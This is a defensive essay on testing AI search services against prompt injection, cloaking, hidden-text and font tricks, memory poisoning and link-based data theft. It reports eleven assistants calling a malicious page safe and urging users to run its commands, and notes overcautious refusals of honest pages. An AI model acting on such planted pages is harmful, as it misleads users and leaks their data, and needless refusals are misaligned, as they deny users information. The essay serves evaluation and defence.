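Until an AI search service opens, an attacker can't ask it a question, see which pages it uses and revise a page in response. This is true even if its index is older than the product, as Bing's was when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search. A developer can plant its own pages in a live index before launch, but it can't anticipate everything that other people will write once the service has enough users to be worth attacking.

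Real accounts also contain information that test accounts usually lack, such as saved preferences, details of past projects and important contacts. Microsoft (2026) uses the term "memory poisoning" for planting instructions or false facts among them. A planted preference for one brand of weedkiller would be easy to notice in an empty test account, but much harder to notice among two years of genuine memories.

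Once a crawler visits an outsider's website, the site owner can find its identifying details in the server log and use them for cloaking, as Tenable did. The developer could disguise its crawler, but honest site owners need a recognisable name to decide whether to let it in.

### How OpenAI handled Tenable's reports

Outside testing helps users only if the developer receives the results and acts on them. On 23 December 2024, a week after OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to all logged-in users, Tenable asked the company for a security contact. An automatic reply directed Tenable to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

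A week later, according to Tenable's advisory on the memory attack, OpenAI referred the researchers to Bugcrowd again. They replied that they couldn't use it, and OpenAI told them that the bounty programme was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day, an OpenAI employee confirmed that the researchers were writing to the right address, and they sent the full report.

Tenable doesn't explain why it couldn't use Bugcrowd, but confidentiality may have been an obstacle. Tenable publishes its findings whether or not the developer has fixed them. When OpenAI started its bug bounty in 2023, the rules required researchers to keep details secret until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, according to Fortune (2023).

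The researchers asked about the search attack five times between 12 January and 16 March 2025. OpenAI replied that it was looking into the report or would ask the relevant teams, but gave no date for a fix. Tenable lists six requests about the memory attack and no replies. It published the search advisory on 24 March, 91 days after first contact, and said OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix. In the meantime, OpenAI had opened ChatGPT Search to people without accounts.

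This is Tenable's account of one set of reports, so it doesn't show how OpenAI usually responds. Perplexity made its first, incomplete fix to Comet within two days. Still, anyone who judged ChatGPT Search by its published flaws in early March 2025 would have missed both of these flaws, although OpenAI had known about them for two months.

### A page that people and models read differently

In December 2025, the security company LayerX tested assistants on a page whose code contained harmless fan fiction about a video game and a string of apparent gibberish. A custom font displayed the gibberish as readable instructions, and the page hid the fan fiction by shrinking it to one pixel and matching its colour to the background. A visitor therefore saw only the instructions, while an assistant that read the page's text received mostly fan fiction. Following the instructions would have given an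 attacker remote control of the visitor's computer.

The researchers asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All 11 said it was, and many encouraged the user to follow the instructions. More pointed questions, written to help the assistants spot the trick, didn't change the result. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) covered the work in March.

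This reverses the usual hidden-text attack, in which the model reads something the user can't see. The assistants didn't follow any planted instruction, so a perfect score on injection tests wouldn't have protected users. Every assistant failed on the same page, so the cause was probably a shared design choice, reading a page's text without displaying it, rather than an unlucky response. LayerX tested only assistants that work this way. The user had also already opened the page, so the test didn't measure whether a search would find it.

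LayerX told seven vendors about the problem and published their replies.

| Vendor | What happened to the report | Reason for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted and fixed | Not applicable |
| Google | Rated high priority, then closed after six weeks | Relies too heavily on social engineering (tricking a person) |
| Anthropic | Closed the same day | Social engineering and content issues are out of scope |
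| OpenAI | Closed the next day | Lacks the required impact and is out of scope |
| xAI | Closed the next day | Model issues are out of scope |
| Dia's developer | Closed after two days | An injection must steal data or act without permission |
| Perplexity | Closed after three days | A known limitation of language models |

LayerX's summary that every vendor except Microsoft called the problem out of scope is slightly oversimplified, since Google first accepted the report and Perplexity gave a different reason.

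The vendors' objection is reasonable, because the attack works only if the user types in the commands. Perplexity compared it to following bad advice from any website. But the user in this test was careful enough to ask the assistant for a second opinion, and it wrongly said the page was safe. The rules that excluded this report would also exclude a report of an AI search service calling a toxic weedkiller safe for pets.

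### What bug bounties pay for

OpenAI's bug bounty originally excluded problems with the model's behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Bugcrowd explained that these are not separate bugs that a developer can fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second programme for safety problems. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

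The 50% rule saves staff from investigating results they can't reproduce, but it excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If an attack worked 20% of the time and 10,000 users encountered it, about 2,000 would be affected. The rule also gives researchers little reason to look for the one-in-1,000 failures that a small pre-launch test is likely to miss.

OpenAI also pays more for ordinary software flaws than for safety problems. Its safety programme, which covers Atlas and other ChatGPT tools, pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Its older security programme now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The older programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities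 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

The November 2026 changes give researchers more reason to examine a product in its first weeks. OpenAI will run short campaigns with separate bonus funds for newly launched features, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that a flaw in a recent feature earns 1.3 times the base payment. These incentives could increase the number of weaknesses reported soon after launch even if the products are no less safe.

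Google makes a similar distinction between a model's output and an attack's effects. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks as content problems, which users can report through the products. The bounty does cover attacks that change a victim's account, steal data or lastingly manipulate the victim's AI environment. An indirect injection that sends someone's email to an attacker qualifies, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. The AI features in Google Search are in the highest-paid group of products, but reporting a page that only causes a false answer there would probably earn nothing.

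A lack of bounty reports about false answers is therefore weak evidence that a service gives few of them. Bounty programmes can also stop working when they receive too many reports. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software until the end of 2026 because it received a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. That programme doesn't cover AI search, but a search service could miss a genuine report for the same reason.

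### Fixes that stop one attack, and changes nobody announces

A developer can respond to a reported attack without removing the weakness behind it, as happened with Perplexity's first fix to Comet. Blocking a phrase, a domain or one hidden-text method will make the original demonstration fail, but an attack using a reworded page may still work.

Narrow fixes can be common in ordinary software. TechRadar describes an August 2026 test by researchers at 1Password, a password manager company, in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one existing way to exploit the flaw. The models that wrote those patches had limited background information, so the figure doesn't apply directly to engineers repairing a search service. But it suggests that testers should try several variants of an attack before accepting that a fix works.

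An attack on an AI search service can stop working even though nobody has fixed the weakness. The planted page may have dropped out of the index, or a better page may have outranked it. The developer may have replaced the model for unrelated reasons. Sometimes the list of sources shows that the page no longer reaches the service. But if the page is still listed, an outsider can't tell whether the model, its instructions or a filter has changed. A new model or ranking formula can also bring back an old weakness without any warning to the people who tested it.

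Public records help with only some of these changes. OpenAI (2025) publishes entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products. The policy doesn't cover flaws that OpenAI finds through its standard internal processes. Google will publish full reports of flaws that are submitted from December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, at least 30 days after the fix. Testers could use those reports to try variants of the original attack, but neither the CVE list nor Google's reports will include routine changes to an index or model.

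### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

Developers can avoid some of these problems by continuing to test the product themselves, as OpenAI does with Atlas. OpenAI's automated attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if it had encountered that text. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection, repeatedly if necessary, before finalizing it. This attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

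OpenAI says the automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attackers had only gotten a model to output a particular phrase or take a single unwanted action. More attempts can therefore uncover kinds of attack that earlier testing missed, but only if the attacker can invent new ones rather than rerun a fixed test set.

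OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and had already released it to all Atlas users when it described the work on 22 December 2025. It also used the findings to improve monitoring and the agent's instructions, and said it could imitate attacks seen in real use to find further weaknesses. Finding and fixing weaknesses this way is much faster than waiting for outside reports. But such updates also make outside testing harder, since anyone who compared Atlas before and after this one would have been testing two different models, possibly without knowing it.

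The method still covers only part of the risk. The simulator assumes that the agent has already encountered the injection, so this is not an end-to-end test in the sense used here, although OpenAI describes the attacker's training as "end-to-end". The attacker tries to trigger actions such as sending emails or making bank transactions, not false answers. OpenAI also gives no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't judge how much safer Atlas became.

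Nolan quotes a more basic objection from Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who says such testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. His main point is sound, because retraining against each new attack doesn't give the agent a reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow, and the next attack may again be one that nobody has tried. But "obvious" seems unfair, since the testing caught attacks that human testers had missed.

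### The case for staged release

No test before launch can reproduce every condition of real use, so a developer can learn from opening a product to a limited group first. The trader reported the theft carried out through the fake Solana interface 25 days before OpenAI extended ChatGPT Search from a limited group to all logged-in users. OpenAI therefore had a real example of a deceptive page getting through every stage of the service while relatively few people were exposed to it.

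A stage of a release can restrict features as well as users. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory, which gave it a chance to see how hostile pages affected the agent before those effects could outlast a conversation. If an attack succeeds, the developer can also pause a small release more easily than one that millions of people rely on.

In a staged release, the first users bear the risk of unknown weaknesses, and they may not understand that risk even if they signed up for early access. This is a good reason to keep payments and private accounts out of the first stage. But releasing the product to everyone at once would expose many more people to the same weaknesses.

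Jones and colleagues warn that a model can seem safe in a small beta test and still fail when it handles billions of requests. If one search in a million leads to harm, a beta test with 10,000 searches has only about a 1% chance of including a harmful one. Criminals may also ignore a product until it has more users, so the rate of harm can rise after the full launch.

Developers can make up for a shortage of attackers by inviting researchers to attack their products. Google's disclosure policy mentions special events and grants that may give researchers access to unreleased products, and OpenAI runs private bounty campaigns on particular kinds of harm. The developer of an AI search service could run a similar campaign, inviting researchers to plant harmless test pages in the live index while only a small group can use the product.

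Unreported failures are harder to deal with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stage covers a million searches, nobody reports any harm, and users would notice and report only one harmful answer in 100. By the 3/n rule, the rate of reported harm is probably no more than about three per million searches, but the actual rate could still be as high as about 300 per million. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by checking a random sample of all answers. It must save the pages as the model received them, because a cloaked page will look harmless when an employee opens it later.

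## What a pre-launch evaluation of an AI search service should cover

An evaluation should record how far a hostile page gets through the service. Developers can do this better than outsiders because they can log every stage. In their shopping experiment, Yin and colleagues logged whether the retriever picked each altered listing, the reranker passed it on, and the generator recommended it. The table gives their full-pipeline results for three attacks on products that started in tenth place.

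| Attack | Retriever picked it | Reranker passed it on | Generator recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
| CORE-reason | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |

The reranker stopped about half of the TAP listings that the retriever had picked, but the generator recommended 94% of those that reached it. A developer who saw only the final success rate of 40.3% wouldn't know that the generator stopped so few. If a later update made the reranker pass everything on, the success rate could roughly double.

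### A test for each stage

Each test in this plan has a baseline without the attack, because the service might have given the same bad answer anyway.

| Stage | Test | Measure | Baseline | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing and ranking | Add a planted page to the index and ask questions it was written to match | Share of runs in which the page is picked, and in which it reaches the context | The same searches without the page | A new, unknown site displaces established sources on a health, money or safety question |
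| Fetching | Serve the service a different page from the one a browser gets; add a hostile comment to a trusted site | Share of runs in which the hostile text gets through | One honest page for all visitors; the same thread without the comment | The service uses the cloaked page, or treats the comment as the site's own text |
| Conversion to text | Hide text in every place a browser doesn't display; show text that the page's code disguises | Share of hidden text kept and of visible text lost | An honest copy of the page | Hidden text reaches the model unmarked, or a visible warning disappears |
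| Reading by the model | Put false claims or instructions straight into the context | Share of answers that repeat the claim or follow the instruction | The same context with an honest page | The rate exceeds a limit set in advance |
| Hand-offs between models | Plant text in one model's report, then send several more user messages | Share of conversations in which another model acts on the text | The same conversation with a clean report | A model treats a stranger's text as the user's or its own |
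| Links and images | Try to send a dummy secret out through addresses, including forwarding links | Share of secrets that arrive at the tester's server | Ordinary answers with links | Any secret arrives |
| Memory | Plant a preference or instruction, then start a new conversation | Share of later conversations affected | The same account without the planted text | A web page changes the memory without the user's approval |
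| Actions | Give the service dummy accounts and a page that asks it to misuse them | Share of tasks with an unauthorised action, by type | The same task with an honest page | Any payment, message or account change without approval |

The ranking test should include obscure questions as well as popular ones, and pages written to influence the retriever as well as the model. It should also vary the number of results the model receives. Dong and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the model received fewer results. Their software always included the planted page, so in a shorter list fewer other pages competed with it. In a real service, a shorter list could also exclude a low-ranked planted page. Only an end-to-end test can show which effect is larger.

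The fetching tests need a real web server, and the service should save the text it received so that the tester can compare it with a browser's copy. Caching can spoil the result, because a tester who edits a page and repeats the question may be testing the old version. Tenable found that ChatGPT didn't fetch a page again if it had already opened that address. Giving each version a new address avoids the problem. To test comments, the tester can build a small forum and give its domain the same status in a test index as a well-known site. Tenable similarly used comments on blogs it had created.

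The conversion test is cheap to run because it doesn't need a language model. The tester compares what a person sees on the page with the text the converter produces. The test should include legitimate pages with collapsible menus and notes for screen readers, because otherwise a developer could pass by deleting useful hidden text.

A frozen-context test is the right tool for the reading stage if the attacks are new. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, shows how much new attacks matter. CAISI tested an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded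 81% of the time.

The new attacks were written using some of the tasks and measured on others, so the 81% doesn't come from attacks fitted to the test questions. A search developer can do the same by writing attack pages for half of its questions and scoring the service on the other half.

When CAISI also tried each of five attack goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. In a search service, every user who asks the target question gives the attacker another attempt without extra effort. Success rates also differed widely between the goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. An evaluation should therefore report each kind of harm separately, since an average could hide a serious harm that occurs often.

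The pass mark should depend on the stage being tested. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. A developer that required zero successful attacks at the reading stage would probably never launch, or would be tempted to stop looking for them. But ordinary software can enforce the rules on links, saved memories and payments, so a single successful attack there should count as a failure.

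In the contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. So a developer whose service uses several models should write its test attacks against the most resistant one, then try them on the others, including any smaller model that only reads web pages.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer is about to launch a general AI search service. All the numbers in this example are invented.

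The testers write 300 harmless questions, half on popular subjects and half on obscure ones. For each question, they write a page with a false claim and a page with a hidden instruction, and they add one at a time to a private copy of the index. They ask each question five times with each page and five times with neither, which makes 4,500 runs. Before starting, the developer sets three conditions for a public release:

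- The 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that repeat the false claim as fact must lie entirely below 5%.
- No run may leak a dummy secret or take an unapproved action.
- At least 80% of answers must be correct when no page is planted.

The results are as follows.

| Outcome | False-claim page, 1,500 runs | Hidden-instruction page, 1,500 runs | No planted page, 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
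| Retriever picks the page | 600 (40%) | 300 (20%) | Not applicable |
| Reranker passes it on | 300 (20%) | 90 (6%) | Not applicable |
| Answer repeats the claim or follows the instruction | 60 (4%) | 0 | 3 (0.2%) |
| Answer is correct | 1,260 (84%) | 1,305 (87%) | 1,320 (88%) |

The false claim appeared in 4% of runs, which is below the limit, but whether the service passes also depends on the interval. The five runs of each question are not independent, because a question that fails once is likely to fail again. The 60 bad answers came from only 24 questions: eight failed in one run, six in two, four in three, two in four, and four in all five. If the testers ignored this and treated the 1,500 runs as independent, they would get an interval from 3.0% to just under 5.0%, and the service would pass.

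The testers should therefore work out a failure rate for each question and calculate the interval from the spread of those 300 rates. Their standard deviation is 0.159, so the interval is

0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.159 / √300 = 0.04 ± 0.018

or 2.2% to 5.8%. The service fails. More repeats of the same questions would narrow the interval only a little, whereas more questions would narrow it much further.

The generator also followed no hidden instructions in the 1,500 runs, but it received the page in only 90 of them. By the 3/n rule, it could still follow such an instruction about 3% of the time when it receives the page, or more often if the 90 runs came from a few questions. The testers therefore put all 300 pages straight into the context, five times each, and the generator followed the instruction in 30 of these 1,500 runs (2%). The first test had missed this weakness because ranking kept the page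 from the generator in most runs. The developer decided to launch without memory or connected accounts.

The logs show that 22 of the 24 failing questions were obscure, and the planted page was often the only detailed source for them. The developer changes the service to require a second source before stating a safety claim as fact. The testers then write 300 new questions, because the developer designed the change after seeing the old ones.

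With one planted page per question, the false claim now appears in 15 of 1,500 runs (1%), with an interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.8%. Correct answers without a planted page fall from 88% to 86%, still well above the limit. But an attacker can also build a second source, so the testers repeat the runs with three planted pages that agree. The false claim then appears in 90 runs (6%), a rate high enough to fail the first condition without calculating an interval.

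These results support a release to a limited group, without memory or accounts, while the developer works on recognising sites that belong to the same owner, but they don't support a public launch. The 5% limit is a judgement about acceptable harm that can't be derived from statistics, so another developer might accept a 6% failure rate against an attacker with three websites. Setting the limit before the test at least stops the developer from choosing one that the service has already met.

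The risk in an ordinary search depends on both these rates and how often a search retrieves pages like those tested. If one search in 10,000 retrieved a false-claim page like those in the first test, a 4% failure rate would mean four bad answers per million searches. A service with ten million searches a day would still give 40 bad answers daily.

### Why the evaluation needs a usefulness score

A service that ignored every web page would pass the first two conditions. In the invented example, the testers could test such a service by switching search off. If it then answered 55% of the questions correctly, it would clearly fail the third condition, and the gap between 55% and 88% would measure search's contribution.

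The evaluation should score answers on whether they are correct. SafeSearch's ratings of how useful an answer seemed don't measure this, because a confident false answer can score well. It is better to use questions with known answers and count unnecessary refusals separately. Some questions should cover new products and companies, because a cautious service is most likely to reject honest pages about unfamiliar subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, dismissed a real software project as fake.

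Testers should also score how useful the service's answers are during an attack. A service might resist a false claim about a weedkiller by refusing to discuss weedkillers at all. Even if the attack didn't help sell the product, it would still keep users from getting honest information about it.

### Testing before the service has a public index

A developer that owns its index can make a private copy, add the planted pages and send it only test questions. The planted pages then compete with real ones, but users can't find them. The copy needs the same crawler, ranking formula and spam filters as the planned service. Pages added directly to the index skip the crawler, so the crawler should collect some of them from a test website.

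This is harder for a developer that buys its results from a search company. It could ask the supplier for a private test index, perhaps in the contract. Otherwise, its testers can add planted pages to the supplier's results, as in SafeSearch, but this doesn't test whether the pages would have ranked.

Live websites can fill part of this gap. The tester publishes pages about an invented subject, waits for the crawler to visit them, and asks questions that no member of the public is likely to ask. Tenable did something similar with its site about its own research team. This method tests the real crawler, index and page converter, but the test pages have almost no competition from other pages.

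Testing a popular question on the live web means manipulating real search rankings, and Dong and colleagues object that this could harm ordinary users. A page about weedkillers and pets that ranks highly enough to mislead the service being tested could also mislead a pet owner, and other companies' crawlers may copy it before the tester takes it down. The page also pushes honest sites down the results. I think this objection rules out publishing false health, safety or financial claims, even briefly.

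It applies less strongly to harmless pages. A tester could publish an accurate page about weedkillers on a new domain, use ordinary search engine optimisation, and record how high it ranks. The tester would then place a false version at the same rank, but only in the sandbox. The accurate page would still push other pages down slightly, but it wouldn't deceive anyone. The method is approximate, because the false page's wording would also affect its rank.

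Sandbox testing also has limits. A private index is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how attackers on the real web might respond to the results they see. Yin and colleagues note that their pipeline lacked several features of real services: query rewriting, personalised search, conversational memory, tools, and checks on the finished answer. Each could strengthen or weaken an attack.

A limited release can test what the sandbox leaves out. While only volunteers can use the service, testers can plant harmless pages in the live index, each containing a marker such as an invented name for a nonexistent lawn tool, and measure how often the marker appears in answers. They can also check whether the rates from the sandbox hold. If the sandbox estimate was that 20% of planted pages would reach the model's context and the live figure is 35%, the developer should revise its other estimates before opening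 the service to everyone.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

A pass applies to one version of the service. The table lists changes that should make the developer test again before release.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Reading, hand-offs, memory and actions | It may resist old attacks and fall for new ones |
| New search supplier or ranking formula | Ranking, fetching and links | Different pages reach the model, and link checks may trust the supplier's domain |
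| New page parser | Conversion and reading | It may keep hidden text that the old one removed |
| New memory feature | Hand-offs, memory and links | An attack can outlast the conversation |
| New connected account | Links and actions | A successful attack can reach more private data |
| Different number of search results | Ranking and reading | The planted page faces more or less competition |

After any of these changes, the developer should also run a smaller end-to-end test, because a change at one stage can affect the others. For example, a new model that writes different search queries will receive different pages even if the index stays the same.

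The evaluation should also test a new model with new attacks. CAISI's best new attacks succeeded 81% of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had looked much safer than its predecessor against older attacks. A developer that only reran its old tests would have recorded an improvement.

A search supplier can alter its ranking formula at any time without the developer's knowledge, and the web changes daily. The developer can watch for these changes by running a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the pages that come back. A sudden shift would be a reason to repeat the ranking tests, even if nobody has announced an update.

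The test set also needs maintenance. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly to fix faults in its attack scenarios, and added new attack goals, such as running a malicious program. SafeSearch's planted pages carry dates, and the developer can regenerate them with a current date so they don't look stale beside fresh results. Dong and colleagues found that pages generated for different dates lost only a little of their effect, so a developer can reuse most cases for some time.

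### What official guidance and the law require

Most official texts now discuss the whole application as well as the model, but none of those described here sets out an end-to-end test for an AI search service.

NIST published a classification of attacks on AI in March 2025. NIST notes that building a model into an application can create new routes for attack, and it lists web pages and documents among the resources an attacker may control. It advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted component, so that a hijacked output can do less damage. The document gives definitions and possible defences but no pass mark or required test.

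In November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and defences against them, which makes it relevant to search services that browse and act. Like the previous edition, however, it is a classification, which NIST intends as a basis for later standards. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems, so these controls may eventually cover hand-offs between models.

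CAISI's work on agent hijacking is the closest of the US texts to a test method. It covers agents with simulated tools rather than the model alone, but it doesn't include a retriever or reranker. Its advice on new attacks, repeated attempts and separate results for each harm also applies to search. Its attack success rates don't carry over because the agent is always given the hostile text, which a search service might not retrieve.

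The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in 2026. It gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but contains little about hostile web pages. (It calls AI "super intelligence" because of a recent executive order on official terminology, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an "adversarial source" told it to take. The Comet attack would fall outside this definition because a Reddit comment told the assistant what to do.

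A developer could still apply these recommended practices to the launch of a search service without waiting for guidance written for one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they include doing a structured risk assessment before deployment and deploying only once the organisation's leadership is satisfied. They also include giving an agent as little access as possible and using independent auditors.

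The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives advice that covers the whole system. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that this advice follows ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard on basic security for AI models and systems. The first step is to make developers and security teams aware that some risk will always remain, whatever product they buy. The advice is not legally binding.

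OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, also addresses whole applications. Its 2025 list, likewise voluntary, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first. OWASP recommends limiting the model's privileges, having a person approve risky actions, labelling outside content, and regularly attacking the application while treating the model as an untrusted user. Another entry covers weaknesses in retrieval by embeddings.

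EU law imposes duties on different parts of a search service. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing and document it. This duty applies to the model, so a search company that buys its model from someone else could launch without testing its own product this way. Article 15, once it applies, will require high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Retrieval-time attacks fit that description, but ordinary web search isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

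The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a pre-launch evaluation of the whole service. Its risk-assessment duty applies only to search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it wouldn't cover a new service with few users. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023. Their owners must assess serious risks, including risks to public health, every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service. The Act doesn't specify planted pages, success rates or confidence intervals, so two companies could meet this duty with very different tests.

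### Whether to limit the service or keep testing it

Security specialists disagree about how much a developer should rely on testing. Some want to limit what the service can do, because testing can't eliminate prompt injection. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks the risk will remain. He concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

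For an AI search service, this would mean reading public pages without access to email, saving nothing from the web to memory, and asking the user before every payment. These restrictions protect even against attacks that no tester has imagined, but they also make the service less useful. The Record reports that David C mentioned one proposed solution whose author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A service without access to a user's calendar can't plan a trip around it, and users may move to a rival with fewer restrictions.

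Supporters of continuous testing can point to the red-teaming contest, in which every model failed but CAISI found that some suffered far more successful attacks than others. More capable models weren't always safer. A developer that assumed all models were equally easy to confuse would have no reason to choose the better one. CAISI concludes that tests have to keep changing because attackers' methods do. Continuous testing also lets a developer keep useful features while reducing attackers' success rate. Its weakness is that each round covers only the attacks that someone has thought of, so users encounter the others before testers do.

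Developers already combine restricted privileges with training that teaches models to rank some instructions above others. A January 2026 request for information on the security of AI agents lists both (Federal Register, 2026). It is harder to decide which should come first when a feature is useful and its tests look good but not perfect.

I think how a developer should protect users from hostile pages depends on whether ordinary software can prevent the harm. A program can block a payment until the user approves it, whatever the model has read. For data theft, lasting changes to memory and actions in a user's accounts, the developer should assume that the model will sometimes obey a hostile page and set its permissions accordingly. An attack that works 1% of the time might be tolerable if it only adds an advertising phrase to an answer, but not if it gives access to someone's email.

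Limits still need testing because they are software and can have faults. OpenAI isolated ChatGPT's browsing model and checked its links, both sensible limits, but Tenable found ways around them. Limits are still easier to test than models. If a link check lets through a forwarding link, it has a definite fault that a programmer can fix, and a tester can then confirm that the same kind of link no longer passes.

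False answers are different because a search service has to answer questions. A developer could stop the service from using unfamiliar websites to answer medical or financial questions, but this would also exclude a new charity or a small manufacturer with a genuine safety notice. Repeated end-to-end tests are the main way to find out whether such a restriction prevents more bad answers than good ones.
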